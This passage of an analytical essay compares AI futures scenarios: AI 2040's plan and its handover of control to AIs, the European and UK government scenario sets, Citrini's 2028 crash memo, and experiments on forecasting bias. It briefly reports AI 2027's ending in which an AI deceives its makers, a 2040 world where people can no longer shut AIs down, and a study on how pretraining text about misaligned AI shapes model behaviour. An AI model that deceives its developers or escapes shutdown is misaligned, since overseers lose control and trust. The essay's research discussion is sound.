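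The rule doesn't fully keep philosophy out of the forecast about China either. Friedman notes that AI 2040's answers to common questions suggest that the Communist Party hasn't yet understood how important superintelligence is, and will change its position once it does. He thinks Chinese leaders might understand the argument perfectly well and still prefer weaker AI that they control. AI 2040 assumes that a rational government that sees the facts will come to agree with it about the danger, which many informed people dispute.

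A commenter on the launch post went further and said that one option was missing, a government takeover of the AI companies. This isn't quite right, since in Plan B the major American companies merge into a single project under the president. But Plan B also includes sabotage against China, and a president could choose one without the other.

### How optimistic a plan should be

The most probing criticism came from a part-time consultant whom the AI Futures Project had employed for a year, mainly to criticise and improve the scenario. The team then asked him to publish his remaining objections alongside the launch. He disclosed the payment and said that the team hadn't reviewed his essay.

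He argues that AI 2040 is an optimistic forecast, something between a forecast and a set of recommendations. AI 2040 leaves out events that its authors thought implausible or undesirable, so a reader can't tell why it includes any particular event. His main example is the handover of control to AIs in 2040. This could be the best future that the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one that they thought would persuade most people. Bayesian Investor noticed the same ambiguity and wrote that the authors "seem careful to avoid saying that such a decision would be wise".

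The consultant wants a much slower handover. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039 and the handover begins in 2040, which leaves ordinary citizens almost no time to understand it, let alone consent. He advised the team to remove every date after the deal, but they put one in the title. He fears that many people will remember only that AI safety researchers want to give power to AIs by 2040.

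The plan's own material can answer some of this. Alexander says that if the AIs need until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should give them until 2100, and Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. So the date matters less to the plan than the title suggests, but that supports the consultant's complaint about the title.

He argues more generally that anyone who writes an optimistic forecast has to decide how optimistic to be, and that this is a political choice. To use invented numbers, suppose a team gives a three-year slowdown a 20% chance of adoption, a ten-year slowdown 8% and a thirty-year slowdown 1%. No fact about the future determines which one they should put in the story. They could choose the one with the best combination of probability and benefit, but then they would have to decide how to weigh the risk of extinction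 against the lives that earlier cures would save.

The choice may also change what other people think is possible. AI 2040 describes its slowdown as "five centuries in five years", and the consultant doubts that anyone wants change that fast, including most people who oppose slowing AI down. If even the cautious side seems to be asking for it, anyone who wants slower change will look unreasonable. I think this is his strongest argument, because it would hold even if every prediction in AI 2040 were correct.

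He makes a similar argument about China. "AI 2040: Plan A" assumes that America and China will race unless a treaty stops them, and proposes a treaty for rivals who expect each other to cheat. He expects AI to cause enough conflict between Republicans and Democrats, and between the Communist Party and the Chinese public, to make both governments cautious even without a treaty. He compares the paper's reasoning to that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union because his reasoning left little room for the two powers to find some way to avoid one, as they then did. Repeatedly telling people that a race is inevitable may also help cause one.

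This goes a little too far. A country can ask for inspections without believing the other side will cheat, and a treaty that can survive distrust also works between countries that trust each other. But the consultant is right that the story puts the treaty first and treats domestic regulation as secondary. The team soon moved closer to his view. By late July, Kokotajlo was telling Rodriguez that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In August the team published proposals for domestic regulation and, according to Hamamoto, wrote that starting at home might be better in reality. This was a change of emphasis, since they had already mentioned a version of Plan A that begins at home, but within weeks of publication they preferred a different order of events from the one in their recommended future.

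The consultant's last objection is that AI 2040 accepts a fast takeoff too uncritically. He says AI has improved enormously on tests while its effects on the world have been underwhelming, and anyone who predicts a sudden jump in its power should explain why that gap will close. Kokotajlo replied that he was sympathetic to the criticisms in general but "very unsympathetic" to this one. He has published predictions about AI and its effects since 2021, and by his own account they have been fairly accurate overall, though he overestimated AI-powered persuasion and underestimated the revenue of AI companies. He added that companies already use AI to speed up their own research, and that this is probably the most important real-world effect.

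That is a reasonable answer about takeoff. But a good record of predicting AI progress is much less reason to trust a prediction about how Beijing would respond to an offer, and it can't determine how much optimism a plan should contain.

### Analysis, persuasion and the values in the ending

When a Semafor reporter wondered whether a hopeful message might persuade people better than fear, Kokotajlo replied that the team aimed at analysis rather than persuasion. He expected to annoy many people through "clumsy framing" and hoped that "more savvy people" would turn the ideas into something more compelling. The paid critic and the published odds both support his claim, since a lobbyist would be unlikely to advertise that the plan has perhaps a one-in-ten chance of adoption.

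However, Alexander says that the team kept the division of the galaxies out of the main text because they worried that "fancy Washington policymakers" would find it weird, and that somebody warned him not to call the payments to citizens a universal basic income. These decisions show that the team arranged the document with persuading an audience in mind, and moved some of its most contestable values to places where that audience was less likely to look. They don't make the analysis dishonest, and the division of the galaxies still appears in an epilogue and a supplement.

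The handover is the largest of these value judgments. In Alexander's version, humans still run everyday policy, but AIs get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that no leader can launch a coup or a war. By 2040 in the story, people have handed over so much that they could no longer shut the AIs down if they wanted to. This is an odd outcome for a plan with reversibility as one of its four principles. AI 2040 justifies it on the grounds that well-aligned AIs would be safer than badly behaved humans. Someone could agree with that and still object because they think people should govern themselves, even if they do it worse.

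How wealth is shared also depends on moral choices. Hamamoto reports that each American adult receives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, from fees that companies pay for permits to run robots and computing power. People elsewhere receive on average $1,200 and $9,000, so the American payment is about 38 times as large in 2032 and about 111 times as large in 2035. The authors say they don't consider this fair. Plan A also divides computing power and robots, giving America 35%, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%, with most of that last share going to nuclear powers and countries that have data centres or make chips. Countries therefore receive what their bargaining position can get them. That may be good forecasting, but it is an odd thing to recommend unless the authors think a fairer division would wreck the deal.

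The payments also have to make up for the loss of work. Rodriguez and Cox say only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Kokotajlo expects people to be very comfortable materially but admits that the social effects are hard to predict. Whether such a life is good depends on what work is for, which can't be settled with an economic model.

Alexander also mentions discussions of which kind of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies. Anyone who holds such an auction assumes that galaxies can be property and that the people alive at the time may distribute them. Few governments have a position on this, so the authors could hardly have taken one from existing politics.

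People who reject these values could write a different plan, and Larsen's call for competing scenarios explicitly included prescriptive ones. The day after the launch, he also listed open research questions about whether Plan A is feasible or even desirable. Alexander describes Plan A as a floor and says that if a politician's vision of the future is worse, voters should demand a better one. Bayesian Investor points to at least one rival, Andrew Critch's Plan M.

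Readers could compare a range of such plans to see which disagreements are about facts and which are about values. A single team can't easily separate these for itself. But the AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on AI 2040, and few groups with other politics have both the money and the desire to do the same.

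## Scenario sets from a European think tank and the UK government

Governments and think tanks often publish several scenarios instead of one, and some choose them by a formal procedure. Several scenarios should cover more of what might happen, and a procedure may stop authors from just picking the scenarios they already had in mind. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and the UK's Government Office for Science have both published sets of AI scenarios and described how they built them, so readers can see how much the teams decided for themselves rather than by procedure.

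### From nine questions to five scenarios

The Centre's project, *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), began with 25 parameters that might shape AI and affect important policy decisions. The team kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another and treated each as a yes-or-no question:

- Can AI agents reliably do common desk-work tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times as fast?
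- Do guardrails prevent large-scale misuse, such as a cyberattack that costs over $100 billion?
- Does anyone know how to align AI that is too advanced for humans to check?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all the others?
- Can anyone download a very large, powerful model?
- Are the American and Chinese governments racing for a decisive advantage?
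- Have at least 20 countries and regions, including America, China and the EU, signed a binding limit on AI development?

Nine such questions allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers. The Centre's team removed the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, a method futures researchers call morphological analysis. It grouped the rest into ten narratives and revised these after experts commented. The final set has five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings.

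The team made important choices before listing any combinations of parameters. It excluded job losses as a parameter because they depend largely on how well AI can work alone. It excluded public backlash, a global recession and a Chinese move against Taiwan because they act mostly through other parameters. These events can still appear in the stories, and one ending includes an invasion of Taiwan, but the procedure doesn't compare worlds with and without them.

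The choice of thresholds also affects how a scenario is classified. The Centre counts a developer as a clear front-runner only if it is a year ahead. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind, so by that definition the story has no clear front-runner, even though a committee of ten people decides what happens to the world.

### What the team struck out

The team describes four kinds of combination that it removed. The last column shows how many of the full 512 combinations each exclusion would remove.

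| Excluded combination | Reason given | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no method for aligning advanced AI | Alignment is less critical when AI is weaker | 128 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, without a treaty | Both can't be true at once | 64 |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more to policy | 128 |
| A US–China race without automated AI research | AI would not become a high enough security priority | 128 |

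The team accepts that powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might exist without large-scale misuse. It says it left this combination out because misuse is more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios, "not because it is unlikely".

Fixing two of the nine answers leaves seven questions open, so this exclusion removes 2⁷, or 128, combinations and leaves 384. Ruling out a US–China race without automated AI research leaves 288. Powerful open models appear in 96 of these, and in all 96 there is large-scale misuse. (The code printed beside the exclusion gives "guardrails" the value 0, which would remove the cases with misuse instead. This looks like a slip, since the explanation says the opposite, and the count is the same either way.)

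The effect is easy to see in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which presents the finished scenarios and is where most readers will start. In the happier ending of Plateau, AI progress stalls, and people benefit from open models that are mostly older or smaller versions. In the other ending, a company called OmniAI releases a powerful open model late in 2027. By December, a research collective has removed its safeguards without making it less capable. Hackers use uncensored copies to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments, and America, the EU and China then ban the open release of models above a certain size.

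This is fine for a hospital that wants to prepare for cyberattacks, just as a fire drill is useful even though fires are rare. But a government deciding whether to ban powerful open models needs to know how often they would do more good than harm, and the set includes no scenario in which they do. Even if the team thought that such models would lead to large-scale misuse in only 40% of cases (an invented figure), every scenario with these models would still show it. The Centre does say in its takeaways that open models encourage innovation and keep power from concentrating, but readers can easily forget a sentence in a summary after a story about ransomware.

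The team also excludes a race without automated research, this time claiming that the combination is unlikely. But governments can race for a technology because they expect it to become powerful. The atomic bomb project, which Aschenbrenner uses as his precedent, was under way long before anyone had a bomb. Someone who thinks rivalry between states can drive a race on its own would have kept these 128 combinations.

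The exclusion that looks most like pure logic also assumes that the front-runner is American. The team reasons that if one developer is a year ahead of everyone, America can't have only a narrow lead over China. But if that developer were Chinese, the leading American developer would also be "less than 1 year ahead" of its Chinese rival, because it would be behind. Read literally, the exclusion therefore removes scenarios in which China has a clear lead and there is no treaty. The team probably didn't intend this, and the example shows how easily a group can miss its own premise even after writing it into code.

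The four exclusions leave 210 of the original 512 combinations. AI greatly speeds up AI research in 168 of the 210, or 80%, compared with half of the original set. This doesn't mean the team thinks fast progress is 80% likely, because a share of combinations is not a probability. The team later regrouped the combinations, and two of the five final scenarios, Plateau and Big AI, have slower progress. The balance between fast and slow futures in the final set therefore came from the team's judgement about which stories were "must-have", not from the 512 combinations.

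### The Centre's safeguards

The team published its definitions, exclusions and reasons, so a critic can find the open-weight decision in a few minutes and reverse it. Finding an equivalent decision in most single stories would take much longer. The team also concedes that judgements of plausibility and relevance vary with people's perspectives, which limits how objective any assessment of them can be.

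The team tried to compensate by consulting 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, deliberately leaving out people with direct ties to industry. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some of the experts expected a long, tense standoff instead, so the Arms Race scenario now has an ending for each outcome.

However, the experts were not independent of the other main documents in this debate. They included Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and the Centre also used AI 2027's forecast of computing power to set upper limits for its own. Any resemblance between the Centre's fast scenarios and AI 2027 therefore shouldn't count as separate evidence for AI 2027. Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor is on the published list of experts, though this may not have been deliberate. The Centre says that some invitees couldn't take part and that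 some perspectives may be underrepresented.

### The UK government's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British ministries a shared set of futures against which to test their policies. The office advises the government on science, and it worked with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry. The team chose six uncertainties and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all of them:

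| Scenario | Capability | Wide access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, so here too people chose the scenarios mostly by judgement. The Centre had dropped job losses because it saw them as only a consequence, but the British team made job displacement one of its six uncertainties. That choice is to be expected from a team that writes for the Treasury and the education ministry. Open Frontier combines weak AI progress with severe tension between America and China, which is close to the combination the Centre had ruled out.

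The two teams made a similar choice about open models, though. Of the British scenarios, Open Frontier has the widest access to AI, and it has a security score of 2, with criminals and hostile states launching frequent cyberattacks. The British set is less one-sided than the Centre's, because open models also narrow the gap with closed ones in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, where security is good. But no British scenario combines good security with open models that fully catch up.

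The most important gap is in the columns for capability and adoption, where every scenario that scores at least 3 for capability scores 4 or 5 for adoption. None describes a future in which AI becomes very capable but organisations take decades to use it, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The team states the premise that excludes this future. It also acknowledges, among the study's limitations, that laws, culture or organisations could keep adoption low even if capability were high.

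The health ministry's use of the scenarios widened this gap. It treated advanced AI as a baseline and worked only with Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which it considered most relevant for stress-testing its policies. This removed both scenarios with slow AI progress, and with them every adoption score below 4. Yet "AI as Normal Technology" draws some of its best evidence for slow adoption from medicine. The ministry did leave the depth of adoption open in its own analysis, but it started only from scenarios with high adoption scores.

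### What the British scenarios hold fixed

The scenarios leave out any policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. This is sensible, and the team states it clearly. But the report also finds that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm without government intervention. Since no scenario includes British intervention, none can show whether it would help, be unnecessary or make things worse.

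The rule is also hard to follow consistently. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries, which include Britain, agree on international safety standards, so the British government must have acted. The same scenario has better healthcare and transformed public services, which would be difficult to achieve in Britain without the state making any decisions.

Even the lowest capability score means AI that is substantially better than today's. Few forecasters would object to that for 2030, given how fast AI has been improving. But the scenarios don't include a case where progress stops, so an official can't use them to test whether a large investment in AI would still pay off if it did.

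The team first developed scenarios for 2030 in 2023, with over 70 experts. It defined two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations, then removed those that seemed incoherent or implausible, leaving 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The team hoped this earlier report, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, would help officials both withstand risks and seize opportunities. But the legal news site Data Protection Report described the set as "five malign scenarios" in *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023).

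For 2026 the team rewrote all five scenarios, separated job displacement from adoption, and added the themes of Augmented Growth to give "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". Balance in this sense is different from neutral coverage. If the team thinks bad outcomes are much more likely than good ones, an evenly balanced set will misrepresent its view. The addition may still have improved coverage, because if the team thought a good outcome was plausible, it should have included one in 2023.

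The office consulted more widely within government than the Centre could, holding workshops for officials from across Whitehall. Its outside advisers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM, whereas the Centre had kept industry out. People at AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but they may overestimate how quickly others will adopt their products. Two researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, advised both teams, which is another reason not to treat the two sets as fully independent.

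### Two axes and four futures

Many organisations use the simpler method common in energy planning, which combines two uncertainties to produce four stories. For example, the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines the pace of AI progress with the skills of the workforce. *Four futures for AI* (2026), a column in the South African trade magazine SA Instrumentation & Control, uses the uncertainties of whether a few firms and countries will control powerful AI and whether anyone will govern it well.

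This method has an advantage over the Centre's because it includes all four combinations, so nobody has to decide that one is irrelevant. The authors' judgement lies mainly in the choice of the two axes, where any reader can see it.

The disadvantage is that everything else is assumed. The South African column begins by saying that the question is no longer whether AI will matter, and none of its four futures can contradict this. Even in the future that the World Economic Forum calls Stalled Progress, AI progresses steadily, but the benefits stall because workers lack the skills to use it.

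The Centre chose morphological analysis because the method could handle more than two dimensions. But it introduces its scenarios with "two key variables": whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or many control it. Readers who don't open the methods page will see something close to a two-axis set and won't learn that the team also made decisions about open models and treaties.

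### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Neither the Centre nor the Government Office for Science says how likely its scenarios are. The Centre considered giving likelihoods but wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead to it, instead of asking which was most probable. The Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its work. It argues that under deep uncertainty even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, so more data or calculation can't resolve that uncertainty.

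There are good reasons not to give scenarios probabilities. If a team wrote "Take-Off: 12%", readers would probably remember the 12 and forget how little evidence lay behind it. An official might also skip a scenario with low odds, although preparing for unlikely disasters is one of the main reasons to have scenarios. The British scenarios also aren't mutually exclusive. The team expects the real future to mix elements from several of them, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%.

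But readers still need some idea of the odds, and without help they may treat every scenario as equally likely. In the British set, this would give slow progress 40%, continued progress 40% and a take-off 20%. These figures depend only on how many scenarios the team wrote for each rate of progress. It wrote two for slow progress, two for continued progress and one for a take-off. A second take-off scenario would have raised the implied chance of a take-off to 33% without any change in anyone's beliefs about AI.

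Some decisions also depend on how likely each scenario is. Officials can adopt a policy that works in all five scenarios without knowing which is most likely. But strict controls on AI might be essential in Take-Off and a waste of money in Slow Burn. Officials can find this conflict by testing the controls against both scenarios, but they need the odds to resolve it.

Both teams express views about likelihood anyway. One of the Centre's headline takeaways is that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". The British report says the market for the most advanced AI is "expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030", which suggests that Open Frontier, where many companies compete at the frontier, is one of the less likely futures. The report doesn't say so where it describes that scenario. Financial Express' *AI and 2030*, an Indian newspaper article, says that the British report doesn't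 predict what will happen and then reports that a few large companies are likely to go on dominating the market. This is a fair summary, because the report both disclaims prediction and says what it expects.

Both teams gave probabilities in words rather than numbers, and they didn't explain how they reached them. "Unlikely" avoids false precision, but it could mean 5% or 35%, and it is harder to check later than a number.

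A team can give useful odds for groups of scenarios without claiming to know the probability of each scenario. The British scenarios fall into three groups, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030. These groups hardly overlap, so the team could have given a rough probability range for each. AI 2040 did something similar by publishing the spread of its authors' estimates, such as 3–15% for the adoption of Plan A. Readers can see from a wide range both what the authors think and how much they disagree.

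Another option is to survey people outside the team. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model a modest, a substantial and an extreme effect of AI on the American economy by 2030. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They also surveyed American adults, whose views varied widely. The median respondent's answers fitted the substantial scenario, in which AI raises GDP by 8% and reduces cognitive employment by 4%. The public may well be wrong, and the paper comes from an institute that belongs to Anthropic, an AI developer with an interest in how people see the technology. Still, the survey shows which scenario is closest to the middle of public opinion.

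In 2023, the Government Office for Science had its experts vote on which futures were the most diverse and informative. It could easily have asked them in the same vote which futures they expected.

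## Citrini's 2028 memo and scenarios that change what they describe

On Sunday, 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small New York firm that writes for investors, published a scenario that also gave no probabilities. Most people know it as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". American share prices fell the next day, and some newspapers blamed the scenario. Its main text is Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo dated 30 June 2028 in which the firm looks back on two years of economic decline. Alap Shah, an outside co-author, supplied the idea.

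### From coding agents to a credit crisis

In the memo, AI coding tools become so good in late 2025 that companies can threaten to build their own software instead of renting it. Software firms have to lower their prices, so they cut staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers cut staff too, and then need fewer software licences. By 2027, AI agents shop for people, comparing every price and avoiding card fees. This ruins companies such as DoorDash and American Express, which profit from customers' habits and impatience.

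Office workers then lose income. Citrini Research estimates that they make up half of American employment and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, and that a 2% fall in their employment cuts such spending by 3–4%. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and thousands like her push down drivers' pay. Companies with weaker sales buy more AI and lay off more people. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

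The trouble reaches lenders in 2027. Private funds had lent heavily to software companies, assuming customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, defaults on a $5 billion loan. Much of the lenders' money came from life insurers, so the losses threaten ordinary people's savings. In the scenario's final months, investors start to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market, because even borrowers with excellent credit may never earn their old salaries again.

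### Where the lost wages go

Citrini Research calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake". The loop depends on the premise that most of the money workers lose stops circulating. In one of the memo's examples, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its workers have lost $30 million. AI suppliers receive half of that, and the other half goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. Total demand falls only if the suppliers, owners and customers spend less of the $30 million than the workers did.

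The economist Paul Krugman argues in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that they wouldn't, because if AI makes companies much more productive, prices fall and people who still have their jobs can buy more. In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports a similar reply from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. The firm said the scenario requires labour income to collapse completely and the owners of capital to spend none of their gains.

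Citadel Securities overstates what the scenario needs. To use invented figures, if the workers spent 95% of their pay and the new recipients spent or invested only 60% of theirs, demand would fall by $10.5 million for every $30 million of lost wages. But the gap in spending has to be large and lasting, and Citrini Research doesn't estimate it. The memo includes a joke that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods, but in the story their owners put $150–200 billion a quarter into data centres.

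Krugman allows an exception if the losers are deep in debt, because they may then have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence of this, but debt is the subject of the memo's second half. The dispute is therefore largely about whether software companies and well-paid homeowners owe enough to turn a shift in income into a slump.

Lichtenberg also reports a historical argument in Citrini's favour. In the "Engels' pause" of early industrial Britain, output per person rose while wages stagnated. This supports the claim that workers can miss out on productivity gains for a long time, but it is weaker support for a crash, since output was growing.

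Citadel Securities expects the price of computing power to slow the replacement of workers with AI, because companies will bid it up until some workers are cheaper. In Citrini's memo, an AI agent that costs $200 a month replaces a product manager who earns $180,000 a year. The agent's price would have to rise 75-fold to match the manager's salary, so this effect matters much more if the $200 figure is far too low.

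The loop also depends on the government responding slowly. In the memo, American politicians are still arguing about payments to displaced workers in mid-2028, a year into the recession. Aschenbrenner took 2020 as evidence that the government can act quickly, because Congress spent enormous sums within weeks of taking Covid seriously. Citrini Research answers that politicians understood the Covid deficits to be temporary, whereas these workers would need support indefinitely. An investor who expects the government to act faster than it does in the memo can accept its whole account of AI without expecting a crash.

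### What else moved the shares

The S&P 500 fell by 1.0% on Monday, 23 February, probably partly because of tariffs. The Supreme Court had ruled against President Trump's tariffs the previous Friday, and the next day he raised the rate of their temporary replacement from 10% to 15%, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026).

The Business Times' *If everything is an AI crisis, then nothing is* lists IBM's worst day since October 2000 among the market's reactions to the memo, but the memo doesn't mention IBM. The Edge Singapore linked the fall to Anthropic's announcement that same Monday that its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. insider.gr's *Το τρίπτυχο που πυροδότησε scare trade*, a Greek market report, also cites a warning by the writer Nassim Taleb about bankruptcies among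 software firms.

PBS reported some large falls that day with no connection to AI, which show how far ordinary news can move a share:

| Shares | Fall | In the memo? | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash, American Express | Over 6.5% each | Yes | General selling of likely AI losers |
| A fund of software companies | 4.8% | The sector is | Anthropic's announcement, Taleb's warning |
| IBM | 13% | No | Anthropic's announcement |
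| United Airlines | 5.2% | No | A snowstorm |
| Novo Nordisk | 16.4% | No | A disappointing drug trial |

The first row is the best evidence that the memo had an effect. DoorDash and American Express are in different businesses, but the memo singles out both as victims, and both fell at least five percentage points more than the market. Investors had already spent weeks selling shares in companies that AI might hurt, so the memo may not have caused all of even these falls. A comparison with similar delivery and card companies that Citrini left out would be a better test. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

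Fahrutdinov's *"Alchemist" who earned 200%* describes Citrini's investments, relaying an account by Bloomberg, which interviewed the firm's founder, James van Geelen. The portfolio included Nvidia, Alphabet, Macronix and MediaTek. The firm had not opened short positions, which are bets on a falling price, against ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express. Van Geelen said he wouldn't have made the memo free if he had known that shares would react. Fahrutdinov gives no information about Shah's holdings.

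### The "not a prediction" disclaimer

In the preface, the authors call the memo "a scenario, not a prediction", and at the end they remind readers that it is still February 2026. The best defence of this label is that investors need to know what could go wrong even when they expect things to go well. According to a summary of a podcast interview, Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), van Geelen gave the scenario a probability of 10–15% and wanted investors to have a pessimistic case alongside their optimistic and middle ones.

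An unlikely scenario can also move prices without misleading anyone, and investors could have believed the disclaimer and still sold. A 38% fall from a peak of about 8,000 would leave the S&P 500 near 4,960, or 28% below its level just before the sell-off. If investors raised their probability of that outcome by slightly less than four percentage points, this alone would justify a 1% fall, ignoring interest and other changes in their expectations.

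The Business Times takes the opposite view, arguing that the label gives the authors "wiggle room" to make improbable claims without vigorously defending them. It finds AI 2027's claims far more outlandish but credits that team with greater conviction.

The label also got lost as the memo spread. The headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) left it out and had the S&P 500 dropping 38% by June 2028. Lichtenberg writes that the essay "insists" software and consulting jobs are currently collapsing, and contrasts this with real job postings for software engineers, which had risen 11% in a year. But in the memo, the collapse in postings comes in November and December 2026. This mistake is easy to make because Citrini Research put invented headlines throughout the text and credited them to real news organisations.

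The disclaimer covers less than its defenders or critics suggest. Citrini can use it to deny expecting the crisis, but still has to defend the claim that spending would collapse if AI improved this fast, since an investor would learn nothing from the memo without that claim. Krugman and Citadel Securities attacked that claim, and saying the memo is "not a prediction" doesn't answer their objection. The memo also ends with an outright prediction, expressing certainty that machine intelligence will continue to accelerate.

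Readers would have learned more from van Geelen's figure of 10–15% than from the label. The preface mentions "left tail risks", which investors would understand as unlikely disasters, but it gives no number. Even the 10–15% figure needs a definition of what counts as the scenario happening, because a story with dozens of dated events can't have a 10% chance of coming true in full. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* explains the definition used by prediction markets, which is that at least three of five conditions occur before July 2028, including unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. People who bet on this question are making a prediction that can be scored, whatever Citrini Research called its memo.

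### How a sell-off could bring a crisis closer

In the memo, falling share prices help cause layoffs. Companies whose shares have lost 40–60% of their value cut staff and buy AI because their boards demand a response. If the memo itself pushed down those companies' shares, it would help bring about part of its own scenario. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics on a similar danger, that falling asset prices can damage a vulnerable economy, not just reflect its condition.

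The February sell-off was too small to show whether this happens. Fortune (2026) reported that the S&P 500 recovered nearly three-quarters of its loss the next day, helped by a chip deal between AMD and Meta. A warning can also make a crisis less likely. Lenders who read about Zendesk may offer software companies less generous loans, and regulators may examine life insurers sooner.

### What AI models learn from writing about AI

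Scenarios might also affect the AI systems they describe. A language model first learns from a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and its developers then train it further to behave as they want. If the pretraining text has many descriptions of AIs deceiving people, the model may learn that AIs behave this way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied how much of the pretraining text was about AI behaving well or badly by adding synthetic documents of either kind. Adding documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

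The experiment concerned writing about AI in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of scenarios. The models were also small by current standards, and the researchers increased the amount of the text they were studying. A single scenario makes up a tiny share of a model's training data. Citrini's memo, at about 7,000 words, would be seven billionths of a trillion-word collection, although copies and commentary would add to that.

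The memo is also unlikely to cause this particular harm, since its AI agents do what their users ask. The race ending of AI 2027, in which an AI deceives its makers, is closer to the material that made the models worse. By the same reasoning, the trustworthy AIs in AI 2040 might make models slightly better.

If the effect matters for larger models, developers can deal with it more easily than authors can, because developers choose the training text. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers consider alignment during pretraining. An author who left a danger out of a scenario for the sake of future models would mislead human readers now, and this experiment didn't measure whether leaving it out would benefit those models.

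### Neutral effects when publication changes the odds

One way to test a scenario's effect is to compare it with a plain table of the same claims. This test works less well when publishing the claims changes how likely they are to come true, because publishing even the table can then help make them true or false.

Suppose the chance of a financial crisis is 10% if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast frightens lenders enough to raise that chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 10% would then be wrong, because publishing it raises the chance to 12%. The author can still be accurate if she accounts for her forecast's effect and publishes 12.5%, which adds 2.5 points to the original 10. If the forecast instead made lenders more careful, so that each point lowered the chance by 0.2 points, the accurate figure would be about 8.3%.

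In cases like this, neutrality of effect could mean publishing odds that stay correct after people react to them, and presenting those odds in a way that doesn't provoke a stronger reaction than they justify. Citrini Research could have come closer by putting van Geelen's odds of 10–15% in the preface and summarising the futures he thought more likely.

Even this standard fails when a forecast has enough influence. If a trusted analyst announces that a sound bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If she announces that it is safe, they leave their money there and the bank survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so she can't use evidence about the bank to choose between them and has to decide which outcome she would rather help to cause.

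## Experiments on how stories change judgements of probability

A forecast can start a bank run only by changing what depositors believe. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how stories change people's expectations, and their experiments are the best available evidence on whether scenarios are neutral in their effects.

### Adding a cause to an event

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

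The second group gave the higher estimate, although any year with both an invasion and a suspension is also a year with a suspension. Psychologists call this mistake, rating a combination of events as more probable than one of the events in it, the conjunction fallacy. The same forecasters made it about oil, and a separate sample of 245 students made it about a flood:

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
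|---|---|---|---|
| US and USSR suspend relations | Invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
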